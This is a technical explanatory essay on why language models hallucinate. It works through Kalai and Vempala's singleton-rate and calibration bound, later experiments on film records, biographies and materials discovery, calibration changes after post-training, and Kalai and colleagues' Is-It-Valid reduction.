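The singleton rate is a share of all documents, including those with no factoid. If one document in fifty reports a lunch and half of those lunches appear nowhere else, the singleton rate is 0.01. A bound of nearly 0.01 on the whole output then means that about half of the model's lunch reports are false, assuming it writes them as often as the source does. The bound is this close to 0.01 only if 7/√n is well below 0.01, which requires millions of documents.

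### Why the bound holds

Kalai and Vempala reverse the order of events in the proof. They start with the training data and then pick the world at random from those that could have produced the data. The probabilities are the same either way, but in this order the trained model is fixed before the truth of the unseen factoids is decided.

The proof first shows that a calibrated model gives unseen factoids about as much probability as the source does. Calibration makes the model's total probability for each group match the source's. If every group contained only seen or only unseen factoids, the unseen groups would therefore get exactly the missing mass. But a group can mix the two, and averaging within it may move some probability from unseen factoids to seen ones. The expected loss is at most the number of seen factoids times the expected probability of an unseen one. This is no more than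 the ratio of facts to falsehoods, because seen factoids are all facts and most unseen ones are false. Miscalibration can lower the probability of unseen factoids further, but by at most the amount of miscalibration.

Next, the proof shows that very little of this probability falls on true statements. Every unseen factoid has the same chance of being true, and sparsity makes that chance at most the ratio of facts to falsehoods. The share that falls on true statements is therefore the same on average whether the model spreads its probability over many unseen factoids or puts it all on one.

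These steps show that the hallucination rate falls below the missing mass minus the miscalibration by an average of at most twice the ratio of facts to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala turn this average into a guarantee with Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative quantity is at least 150 times its average with probability at most 1/150. Multiplying 2 by 150 gives the constant 300. The 1/150 probability uses up two thirds of the permitted 1% chance of failure, and the remaining third covers replacing the missing mass with the singleton rate.

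The factor of 300 is therefore needed to make the bound hold with near certainty, but for some kinds of fact it is so large that it can leave no bound at all. For example, each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the inequality is empty unless the singleton rate is higher than that. The bound on the average is much tighter. If the source mentions everyone equally often and all dates are equally likely, the steps of the proof give an expected shortfall of at most about 2/365, or 0.0055. A calibrated model that has seen the birthdays of 80% of these people will, on average, give false birthdays in at least 19% of its output.

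The first step also assumes that the source is expected to mention all unseen factoids equally often. Without this assumption, Kalai and Vempala prove only a weaker version, Corollary 2, in which the third term is n times as large. In the example with a million documents, the term rises from 0.0003 to 300. Das and Srivastava use a separate argument, based on how much probability a model gives to unseen statements, to show that a large enough training set would not eliminate hallucination, a hope they say the weaker result might encourage.

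### A calibrated model that reaches the bound

Kalai and Vempala also describe a simple calibrated algorithm whose hallucination rate is close to the lower bound, which shows that the bound cannot be raised much and still hold for all calibrated models. The algorithm memorises the facts in the training data and calculates the singleton rate. It then gives the unseen factoids a total probability equal to the singleton rate, divided equally among them, and divides the remaining probability equally among the memorised facts.

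This model's hallucination rate can't exceed the singleton rate, because it makes errors only when it produces an unseen factoid. It is also close to calibrated, because its factoids fall into at most two groups, seen and unseen, and the total probability it gives each group is wrong only by the error in the Good-Turing estimate. For a million documents, the miscalibration is at most 0.0073 with 99% probability. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and one fact per million falsehoods, the lower bound on the model's hallucination rate is about 0.185, so the rate lies between 0.185 and 0.20.

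Nobody would want to use such a model, because it would generate statements about an obscure lunch as often as about a famous battle. But the example shows that calibration alone doesn't force the rate of false statements above the singleton rate.

A calibrated model can also hallucinate much more often than the singleton rate if it has learned little. A model that gives every factoid the same probability is perfectly calibrated under this definition, since it has one group and the group's average is correct, yet almost everything it produces is false. The theorem establishes only a minimum, although Kalai and Vempala's abstract describes the hallucination rate as "close to" the singleton rate, and Das and Srivastava summarise the result in the same way.

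### Facts that appear often and facts that follow rules

The theorem applies to several kinds of fact at once, with a separate singleton rate for each and slightly larger error terms. Kalai and Vempala use this to compare lunches with references to publications. If half of all posts about lunch appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of its lunch reports.

References are different because people publish to be read. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, except perhaps in the first days after publication. In *When calibration goes awry*, the summary of a 2024 talk, Kalai notes the irony that the estimate is small for references, a notorious source of hallucinations. In 2023, a court fined lawyers $5,000 over a filing that contained invented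 cases.

The theorem can't explain such errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may cause them, because even a model with more parameters than there are articles has to use those parameters for many other kinds of information. If they are right, letting the model consult a database of facts while it writes should help, even if the database contains nothing beyond the training data. However, they assume that the singleton rate for references is low and don't count references in any training set.

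There is also no statistical reason for errors about facts that follow a rule. A model may never have seen the inequality 572 < 120523, but it can learn how to compare numbers from other examples. Researchers often class such mistakes as errors of reasoning or arithmetic rather than hallucinations. Many facts fall between the two types. If a model has seen that Alexa Wilkins had lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday, it could correctly state that she has eaten there without having seen that second fact.

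### Whether more data would help

A larger training set can reduce the missing mass, at a rate that depends on how common each fact is in the source. With a million equally common facts, the missing mass is about 37% after a million documents and 0.7% after five million.

Real sources mention a few facts constantly and most facts rarely. Kalai and Vempala point out that a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once in power-law distributions, however large the dataset. They add that developers remove duplicates from training data, and that documents such as public meeting minutes contain many unremarkable facts recorded nowhere else.

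But even if a constant fraction of entities appear only once, the singleton rate can fall as the data grows, because it is the number of singletons divided by the number of documents. Suppose the probability of the i-th most common fact is proportional to 1/i². A sample of 10,000 documents contains about 138 different facts, and a sample of a million contains about 1,380. About half of the different facts are singletons in both samples, but the singleton rate falls from 0.7% to 0.07%. If the probabilities are proportional to 1/i¹·¹ instead, a hundred times as much data eventually lowers the singleton rate by only about a third. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on the singleton rate in actual training data, which Kalai and Vempala don't measure.

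### Giving up calibration

The bound subtracts miscalibration, so a sufficiently miscalibrated model need not hallucinate, which is why Kalai and Vempala don't claim that hallucination is inevitable. For example, a model that only ever writes "yay" never hallucinates. In the example with a singleton rate of 0.20, a model with a miscalibration of 0.20 could in principle make no errors.

Low cross-entropy does not force a model to make errors either. Kalai and Vempala turn any model that hallucinates into one that writes "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise copies the original. The new model hallucinates in less than 1% of its output. Each real text is still at least a hundredth as probable as before, so the loss rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document. This is a small increase for a long document, whose total loss may be thousands of bits.

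Ordinary pretraining is unlikely to stop at a miscalibrated model, since it pushes models towards calibration, but the theorem takes miscalibration as given and does not account for that pressure. The theorem also leaves out prompts. Kalai and Vempala note that hallucination becomes unnecessary if every prompt already contains the relevant fact, and that a single misleading prompt, repeated by every user, could make the hallucination rate very high. Kalai and colleagues later extended the analysis to prompts and to replies such as "I don't know".

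## Do trained models err at the predicted rate?

Kalai and Vempala's inequality relates a model's hallucination rate to the singleton rate and the miscalibration. Checking it requires all three numbers, and the miscalibration depends on how probable every fact is in the source of the training data. Nobody knows those probabilities for ordinary text, so experimenters build an artificial source and train models on samples from it.

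Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether trained models err at the predicted rate, using film records and invented biographies. The final version appeared in February 2026.

### Film records

Each record comes from the film database IMDb and lists an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. To make some records more common than others, Miao and Kearns copied each one a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few very large ones. They then sampled 10,000 records from the enlarged collection and trained a bigram model, which predicts each entry from the one before it. They could get almost any singleton rate without changing the sample size by adjusting one parameter of the Pareto distribution.

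Each trained model generated 10,000 records, and any record not in the set of true records counted as a hallucination. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose nearly linearly from about 0 to about 50%, and miscalibration also rose.

A model can hallucinate at half the singleton rate without violating the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration. If every record in a sample of 10,000 is a singleton and half the output is false, miscalibration must be at least about 0.43 for the inequality to hold. But Miao and Kearns use the inequality as a guide and don't check it numerically, since the coefficients varied widely between models and datasets. Their results support the predicted direction of the effect better than its predicted size.

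The bigram model also makes errors that have little to do with missing facts. It predicts the year from the genre alone, so after "Drama" it can write any year that followed "Drama" in training, joining the start of one true record to the end of another. A sample with fewer singletons usually contains fewer different records, and so fewer ways to make a false join, which may explain some of the correlation.

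### Invented biographies

For the second experiment, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older neural models, two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset. The data used four sentence templates to describe 10,000 invented people, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less, and they also learned faster.

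The next experiment changed the miscalibration while keeping the singleton rate of the original data fixed. T5-Small trained normally for two thirds of the run on a dataset with a singleton rate of 27.65%. For the rest of training, a random 5% of the examples counted ten times each. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%.

Miao and Kearns measured accuracy by asking the model to complete sentences such as "[Name]'s birthday is". Accuracy stayed at about its level before the repetition began. A model that continued training normally became slightly more accurate, but its hallucination rate stayed high.

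The 40% figure is for T5-Small. In both GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased hallucination, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8 to 10%. Repetition at both ends made little difference in any of the four models. The GPT-2 results are probably the better guide to chat models, because GPT-2, like most chat models, uses a single network to read its input and write its output, whereas T5 uses a separate network for each. However, all four models are tiny by current standards.

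### Why repetition can reduce hallucination

Suppose a calibrated model gives 80% of its probability to facts it has seen and 20% to unseen statements, nearly all of them false. Training then repeats a tenth of the seen facts ten times. If this multiplies their weight by ten, from 8 to 80, and changes nothing else, the seen facts have a total weight of 72 + 80 = 152 and the unseen statements still have 20. The hallucination rate falls from about 20% to about 20/172, or 11.6%.

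This model is badly miscalibrated, by about 0.39, because the repeated facts make up 8% of the source but 47% of the output. Subtracting 0.39 from a singleton rate of 0.20 gives a negative number, so the theorem no longer implies that the model must hallucinate. The improvement is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't predict its size.

Miscalibration reduces hallucination only if it moves probability towards true statements, since a model that gives too much probability to false ones is also miscalibrated. Miao and Kearns attribute the improvement to such a shift: repetition makes the model overconfident about facts it has learned, so it samples less often from the uncertain region where singletons and plausible falsehoods look alike. They warn that the model may also bring up the repeated facts too often, but their result is still a reason to question the common practice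 of removing all duplicates from training data.

Calculating the theorem's miscalibration requires knowing the source's probabilities, so Miao and Kearns propose a substitute for use with real data. They group statements by the probability the model gives them, then compare each group's share of the training data with its share of the model's output. They measure the difference between the two distributions with a standard measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, and replace miscalibration in the bound with √(D/2). In the film experiments, D rose and fell with miscalibration.

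But the new inequality can't hold for every model. If a model repeats its training records at exactly their training frequencies, D is zero, so the inequality requires a hallucination rate close to the singleton rate, even though this model never produces a false record. To rule out such cases, the comparison would have to use text the model was not trained on.

### Singletons and scientific discovery

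A statement missing from the training data may be true, and in science a new true statement is valuable. Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no room for this, because they make every unseen statement equally unlikely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, add a "frontier" of promising unseen candidates, each of which is true with a probability between α and β given the training data. Let ρ be the share of the model's unseen output that falls outside the frontier. Apart from small error terms, and if the model never gives a frontier candidate the same probability as a seen fact, the expected probability of a discovery is

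at least α(1 − ρ)(singleton rate − miscalibration)

at most β(singleton rate + miscalibration)

With a singleton rate of 0.4, a miscalibration of 0.05, α = 0.1, β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, discoveries make up between about 2% and 14% of the output. Every false candidate on the frontier is a hallucination, so a model whose candidates there are true half the time produces one hallucination for each discovery.

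To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, the Materials Project, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 copy. The training sets had singleton rates from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it matched the recorded formula exactly.

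The models made more discoveries as the singleton rate rose. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the test materials when trained on data with no singletons and 27.8% when trained only on singletons. Discoveries also rose with the singleton rate in a second task, which asked for single edits to DNA sequences to produce a specified activity in cells.

Hallucination followed the theory in one test but not in another. On held-out materials from the 2024 database, discoveries and hallucinations both became more common as the singleton rate rose. On the newer materials, 98 to 99% of the output was unseen at every singleton rate, and as the rate rose, discoveries made up more of that output and hallucinations less. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that the newer materials contain a different mix of elements, and that the singleton rate estimates only what is missing from the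 source the sample came from.

They measured calibration from the 16 attempts, treating the share of attempts that gave a formula as the model's confidence in that formula. Expected calibration error is calculated by grouping answers into bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. After one pass through the training data, this error was nearly the same at every singleton rate. After three or five passes, the error increased with the singleton rate, and discovery no longer increased with it. This fits the lower bound, which subtracts miscalibration.

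But these experiments test a looser idea than the theorem. In the materials task, a singleton is a chemical system, meaning a set of elements, that occurs once in the training data. Water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so a dataset with one example of each has no singletons, even though it contains two different facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues also chose the examples to produce each singleton rate, whereas the Good-Turing argument needs a random sample.

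They ruled out one simpler explanation, that singletons help by making the training data more varied. They built datasets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 chemical systems, and discovery still rose with the singleton rate. The same control would make the film results easier to interpret.

### Calibration before and after post-training

How much the theorem matters for real models depends on how well calibrated they are. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-training tends to damage calibration even when it improves accuracy. The GPT-4 plots from 2023 are an early example, in which confidence matched accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning.

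*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It recorded the probability that each model gave to each of the four options.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
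|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The average error rose from 0.06 to 0.22. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues removed the chat format from the prompt, the error fell somewhat but most of the increase remained, which suggests that it comes mainly from the training. The models were also more confident in an answer that appeared as their own than in the same answer from a user.

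Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a model is calibrated when it writes its own answers. To test this, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each of a large set of open questions and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The paper uses the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If the largest group has 35 of the 50 answers, the confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model's most common answer should be right for about 70% of such questions.

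In more than 650 experiments on mathematics and factual questions, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. One model stayed fairly well calibrated after fine-tuning on example answers but not after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. *BaseCal* (2026) also describes systematic overconfidence after post-training, and plots it for three model families on trivia questions.

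Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training loss. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, its average loss for predicting whether it is right is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. Pretraining should make such easy improvements, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts answering. Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same loss, but preference training and reinforcement learning do not. A model often can't predict its final answer before it has done the working, which also explains why base models lost their calibration on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step.

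### Why these tests do not measure the theorem's calibration

In a multiple-choice test, the correct answer is among the listed options and the model only has to pick a letter. The theorem concerns a model that writes without listed options, and it compares the probability the model gives each statement with that statement's frequency in the source. A model could give well-calibrated probabilities to the letters A to D and still never hallucinate, because it answers every open question with "I don't know". *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), which measured calibration on medical exam questions, called measuring calibration in long-form text an open area of research.

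The open-question test by Nakkiran and colleagues is closer to the theorem, but it still starts from a question and checks only the most common answer. An expected calibration error of 0.22 is an average over answers to test questions, while the theorem's miscalibration is a total over all possible factoids, so subtracting 0.22 from a singleton rate does not give a valid bound.

Overconfidence after post-training does not show that a model hallucinates less. Suppose a model does not know someone's birthday and spreads its probability over the year. If post-training moves all of that probability to one date, the model's calibration becomes much worse, but its answer is as likely to be wrong as before.

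### Accuracy and frequency in pretraining data

A model with perfect memory would correctly state a fact that occurs only once in the training data (a singleton). The theorem uses singletons only because their number indicates how many other facts are missing from the data. A model that gets a singleton wrong therefore makes an error that the theorem does not require.

Models often err on questions about entities that appear only once in their training data. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training corpus is public, on four-option questions about entities that occur exactly once in the corpus and about very frequent ones. The smallest model tested, with 7 billion parameters, correctly answered 54% of the questions about once-seen entities and 87% of those about frequent ones. The largest, with 32 billion, correctly answered 68% and 92%.

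Random guessing would give 25%, so the models retained something from a single mention. A simple classifier using the smallest model's internal activations distinguished its correct from incorrect answers about the rare entities with a score of 84%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model stores facts it fails to express. But they tested post-trained models on multiple-choice questions, so the 46% of wrong answers is not the hallucination rate defined in the theorem. Their search also matched only exact names, so it could miss paraphrases.

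Models also make mistakes about facts they can recall. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. Models from four leading developers often chose the wrong scientist, even when they correctly answered a direct question about the deciding fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that associations common in the training data outweighed the evidence in the prompt.

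*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that larger countries tend to be mentioned more often in OLMo 2's corpus, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model can therefore often identify the larger of two countries by choosing the one mentioned more often, but this shortcut will give wrong answers about large countries that are seldom mentioned.

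### What nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have published the singleton rate for facts in the training corpus of a frontier model. Developers keep most of these corpora private, and facts are hard to count even in a public one. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact whenever its two entities occur in the same sentence. By that rule, "Ana did not order the soup" counts as a report that she ordered it. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates frequencies in OLMo 2's corpus from a random tenth of the documents, and an entity that occurs once in that tenth may occur many times in the rest.

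Counts of entities don't give the singleton rate for facts. *LMEnt* (2025) lists 993,000 entities that are hyperlinked exactly once in a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens, though the text may mention them many more times without a link. They account for about 0.9% of the corpus's 115 million hyperlinks. The singleton rate for facts could be much higher, because forty texts may mention a person while only one gives their birthday.

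Sampling error would be negligible for a billion independent documents. The hard part is to decide when two passages state the same fact.

The theorem's other two quantities, the miscalibration over facts and the share of false statements in unprompted output, are also unknown for real base models. Someone would have to measure both on a model with a public corpus. OLMo 2 would be a natural candidate, since its base models are public too.

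## Why would producing valid text be harder than judging it?

Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers arbitrary facts in text that a model writes without a prompt. But language models also miscount letters and garble references to widely cited papers, and people mostly use them by asking questions. Kalai and colleagues cover all these cases with one inequality, published in a 2025 preprint and in *Nature* in 2026.

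The argument uses a reduction, a standard tool in computer science. If a solution to one problem can be converted into a solution to another, the first problem is at least as hard as the second. Any language model can be converted into a classifier that tells valid strings from errors, so generating valid strings is at least as hard as classifying them. If that classifier makes many mistakes, and the model is calibrated in a certain weak sense, the model must also generate many errors.

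### The Is-It-Valid problem

The Is-It-Valid problem is a test with two kinds of string in equal parts. Half come from the source p, which by assumption produces only valid strings. The other half are errors, each equally likely to appear. A string x therefore turns up with probability

D(x) = p(x)/2 if x is valid, and 1/(2|E|) if x is an error

where |E| is the number of errors. The classifier has to accept the valid strings and reject the errors. Its misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the probability that it gets a string wrong. Flipping a coin gives a rate of 0.5.

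A language model p̂ can be used as the classifier by accepting a string x if p̂(x) > 1/|E| and rejecting it otherwise. The threshold is the probability of getting any particular error in a random draw from the test's errors.

The misclassification rate has two parts. Let a be the share of all errors that the classifier accepts, and let b be the probability that a text from the source is one that it rejects. Each kind of string makes up half of the test, so

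err_iiv = (a + b)/2

### The inequality and its proof

Let A be the set of strings that the classifier accepts. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any error-free source and any model,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid strings and δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|. The last quantity compares the total probability that the model gives to the accepted strings with the total that the source gives them.

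The proof counts the model's errors separately above and below the threshold:

- Above the threshold, the classifier accepts a × |E| errors. The model gives each of them a probability of more than 1/|E|, so together they have a probability of at least a.
- Below the threshold, the source gives the rejected strings a total probability of b. The model's total for them differs from b by exactly δ, so it is at least b − δ. Some of this may fall on valid strings, but there are at most |V| of those, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on errors.

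Adding the two amounts gives a + b − |V|/|E| − δ, and a + b is 2 × err_iiv.

The factor of 2 puts the two error rates on the same scale, since a coin-flipping classifier has a misclassification rate of 0.5, whereas a generator's error rate can reach 1. It therefore doesn't mean that generation is twice as hard as classification.

Suppose there are 100 people, each with 365 possible birthdays. Of the 36,500 possible statements, 100 are valid and 36,400 are errors. The source produces each valid statement with probability 0.01. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays and correctly gives each a probability of 0.01. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads 0.01 evenly over all 365 dates, so each of those statements has a probability of 1/36,500.

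This is just below the threshold of 1/36,400. The classifier accepts the 80 learned birthdays and rejects everything else, including 20 true birthdays. It accepts no errors, so a is 0, b is 0.20 and err_iiv is 0.10. The model and the source both give the accepted strings a total of 0.80, so δ is 0. The bound is

0.20 − 100/36,400 − 0 = 0.197

and the model's true error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or 0.199.

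The guesses fall very close to the threshold, but this does not affect err_iiv. If the threshold were slightly lower, the classifier would accept all 7,300 statements about the 20 strangers. Of these, 7,280 are false, which is a fifth of all errors, so a would be 0.20, b would be 0, and err_iiv would still be 0.10.

Other models of the same source give quite different results.

| Model | True error rate | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Lower bound |
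|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned 80 birthdays, spreads its guesses over all dates | 0.199 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.197 |
| Has learned nothing, gives every statement the same probability | 0.997 | 1 | 0 | 0.997 |
| Matches the source exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| States only the 80 birthdays it has learned | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | none |
| Has learned 80 birthdays, always gives the same wrong date for each other person | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | none |

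A model that states only the birthdays it has learned makes no errors, while one that confidently makes up a birthday for everyone it doesn't know is wrong a fifth of the time. Both have a δ of 0.20, so the inequality doesn't require either to make errors and can't distinguish confidently making up answers from saying nothing.

Another test of the inequality is a model that always answers "I don't know", a case Horokh and Rizzo (2026) work through in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT. The model makes no errors, but its classifier rejects every valid string except "I don't know". If that reply makes up 10% of the source, b is 0.90. The model gives the reply a probability of 1, so δ is also 0.90, and the two cancel.

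### Why pretraining makes δ small

The inequality is informative only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small because a model with a large δ could easily reduce its loss. Multiply the probability of every accepted string by a number s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The cross-entropy becomes

L(s) = L(p̂) − p(A) × log s + log(1 + (s − 1) × p̂(A))

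At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of this function is p̂(A) − p(A), whose size is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change to s in the right direction reduces the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss must therefore have a δ of zero, provided that training could have made this change.

For instance, if a model gives the accepted strings a total of 0.9 and the source gives them 0.8, the slope is 0.1. The best choice of s is 4/9, which lowers the model's total to 0.8 and reduces the loss by 0.044 (in natural logarithms). This reduction is very small compared with the loss on a long document, so training may achieve it late or only in part.

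The proviso matters because no single setting in a network corresponds to s. To imitate the rescaling, the network would have to change its next-word probabilities so as to raise or lower the probabilities of exactly those complete strings above the threshold. A trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two, generally can't do this. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a small δ only from classes of models "powerful enough to approximate such simple rescaling".

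The argument also concerns the loss on the source, whereas training reduces the loss on a sample from it. A network that trains on the same documents many times can memorise them, and its training loss may then be at a minimum while its δ is large, as with the model that states only the 80 birthdays it has learned.

Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement. The table shows that a model that has learned nothing can satisfy it. In a December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala pointed out that any coarsened version of the source distribution also satisfies it. Kalai and Vempala's earlier measure adds up the differences over all groups of equally probable statements. The new measure, δ, uses a single total, so if each string states one fact, δ can't exceed the earlier measure in its exact form. A theorem that subtracts δ is therefore stronger in this respect.

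Kalai and colleagues write that an auditor can easily estimate δ by comparing the share of real texts above the threshold with the share of the model's own texts above it. But the threshold depends on |E|, the number of plausible errors, which nobody knows for ordinary text. The real texts should also be ones the model hasn't trained on, because memorised texts are too likely to be above the threshold.

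The bound applies only when δ is small, so it doesn't rule out a system that never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues describe one made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers a fixed set of questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", does well-formed sums and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Its δ is large if the source contains many other answers. In OpenAI's summary for general readers, they describe the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception, because models can abstain. Vempala said in his talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

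### Adding prompts

In the version with prompts, each string is a pair, made up of a prompt c and a response r. Prompts arrive with fixed probabilities, and each has its own sets of valid responses V_c and erroneous responses E_c. The classifier accepts a response if its probability given the prompt is more than one divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. The errors in the test now consist of a random prompt with a random wrong response to it. The inequality becomes

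err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − (largest |V_c|)/(smallest |E_c|) − δ

and the proof is the same apart from an average over prompts. If the only prompt is an empty one, it reduces to the first version.

A single prompt with few wrong answers can make the middle term large. A true/false question has only one wrong answer, so including one among a million questions about birthdays makes the term at least 1 and leaves no useful bound. Applying the theorem to the birthday questions alone avoids this, but then δ has to be small for those questions too.

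The theorem also assumes that the training data consist of correct replies to the kinds of prompts users will send. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic for pretraining and expect more errors when the assumption fails. The framework also cannot handle a question whose right answer depends on something outside the conversation. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, but gets an answer about mobile phones.

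Das and Srivastava expect the conclusions of Kalai and Vempala's simpler framework to hold in more realistic settings too, and cite this extension for prompts.

### Arbitrary facts again

The inequality lets us study how often a model errs by studying how well it can classify. In learning theory, a standard measure of how hard a classification task is is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of examples for which every combination of yes and no answers is possible. Suppose someone picks one date for each of 100 people and asks whether it is that person's birthday. Any combination of answers is possible, so the dimension is at least 100, and it grows with the number of people. Learning all the answers may therefore take about as many examples as there are people. The rules of spelling and grammar can be described much more briefly, so a learner can pick them up from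 far fewer examples.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise with a model they call Arbitrary Facts. Each question has a set of possible answers, each equally likely to be the correct one, independently of every other question. The source gives either the correct answer or "I don't know", in proportions that may differ between questions. Each answer has only one wording. In this model, a singleton is a question that is answered exactly once in the training data, not counting replies of "I don't know".

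For N training examples, any learning algorithm then satisfies, with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest |E_c|) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 in the second term is the number of valid responses to each question, namely the correct answer and "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues, who give the full proof in the supplement to the *Nature* article, again pick the correct answers after the model has finished training. For a question that the training data never answer, the model's probabilities can't depend on which answer is correct. The classifier accepts or rejects each of the 365 dates, and it errs when it rejects the true date or accepts a false one. Any given date is far more likely to be false than true, but each false date carries much less weight in the test, so accepting a date and rejecting it add the same error on average. The classifier therefore does no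 better than a coin toss on these questions, whatever probabilities the model assigns. Twice its misclassification rate is at least roughly the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

How much of the singleton rate survives the subtractions depends on the size of the training set. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 0.20 and a δ of 0:

| Training examples | 2/364 | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on errors |
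|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.90 | none |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.180 |

With fewer than about 300,000 examples, the third term alone exceeds 0.20. Much of that term comes from rounding, though, because the proof replaces sharper expressions with a simpler one. For a million examples, the sharper expressions add up to about 0.027 rather than 0.118, which would give a lower bound of 0.167.

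This theorem does much better than Kalai and Vempala's on birthdays. Theirs subtracts 0.82 because it relies on Markov's inequality. The new theorem assumes that answers to different questions are independent, and a sum of many small independent quantities is rarely far from its average. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but less so for employers or home towns, which relatives and colleagues often share.

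The bound is also nearly the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm with a δ of 0 that memorises every answer in the training data. On other questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate exceeds the singleton rate by at most 13/√N, or 0.013 for a million examples.

This algorithm also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem. If the data contains answers to 30% of questions about obscure people and refusals for the other 70%, a calibrated model reproduces those proportions. Asked about an obscure person absent from its training data, it still answers 30% of the time, and nearly all those answers are wrong. A larger share of refusals lowers the singleton rate and therefore the bound, but the proportions alone don't show that the model should refuse every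 time.

### Models that fit the task badly

A classifier can also fail on facts that follow a rule if its design doesn't suit the rule, and more training data can't remove this part of the error. Learning theory measures it by the lowest misclassification rate that any classifier of a given design can achieve. Kalai and colleagues call this rate opt(G), where G contains the classifiers produced by every possible setting of a language model's parameters and every possible threshold. Since no classifier in G can do better than opt(G), the inequality still holds with opt(G) in place of err_iiv.

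When each question has exactly one valid answer and at least C options, a simpler bound holds without any calibration term:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

The proof uses a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1. The classifier therefore accepts each answer with the same probability that the model gives it, so its average misclassification rate follows directly from the model's error rate.

The paper's example is a trigram model that has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of..." with either "her mind" or "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both sentences, so no classifier based on it can do better than chance. With C = 2 and opt(G) = 1/2, the lower bound on the error rate is 1/2. We can check this directly. If the model writes "her mind" with probability q, it is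 wrong with probability 1 − q after the first sentence and q after the second, so the average is 1/2 whatever q is.

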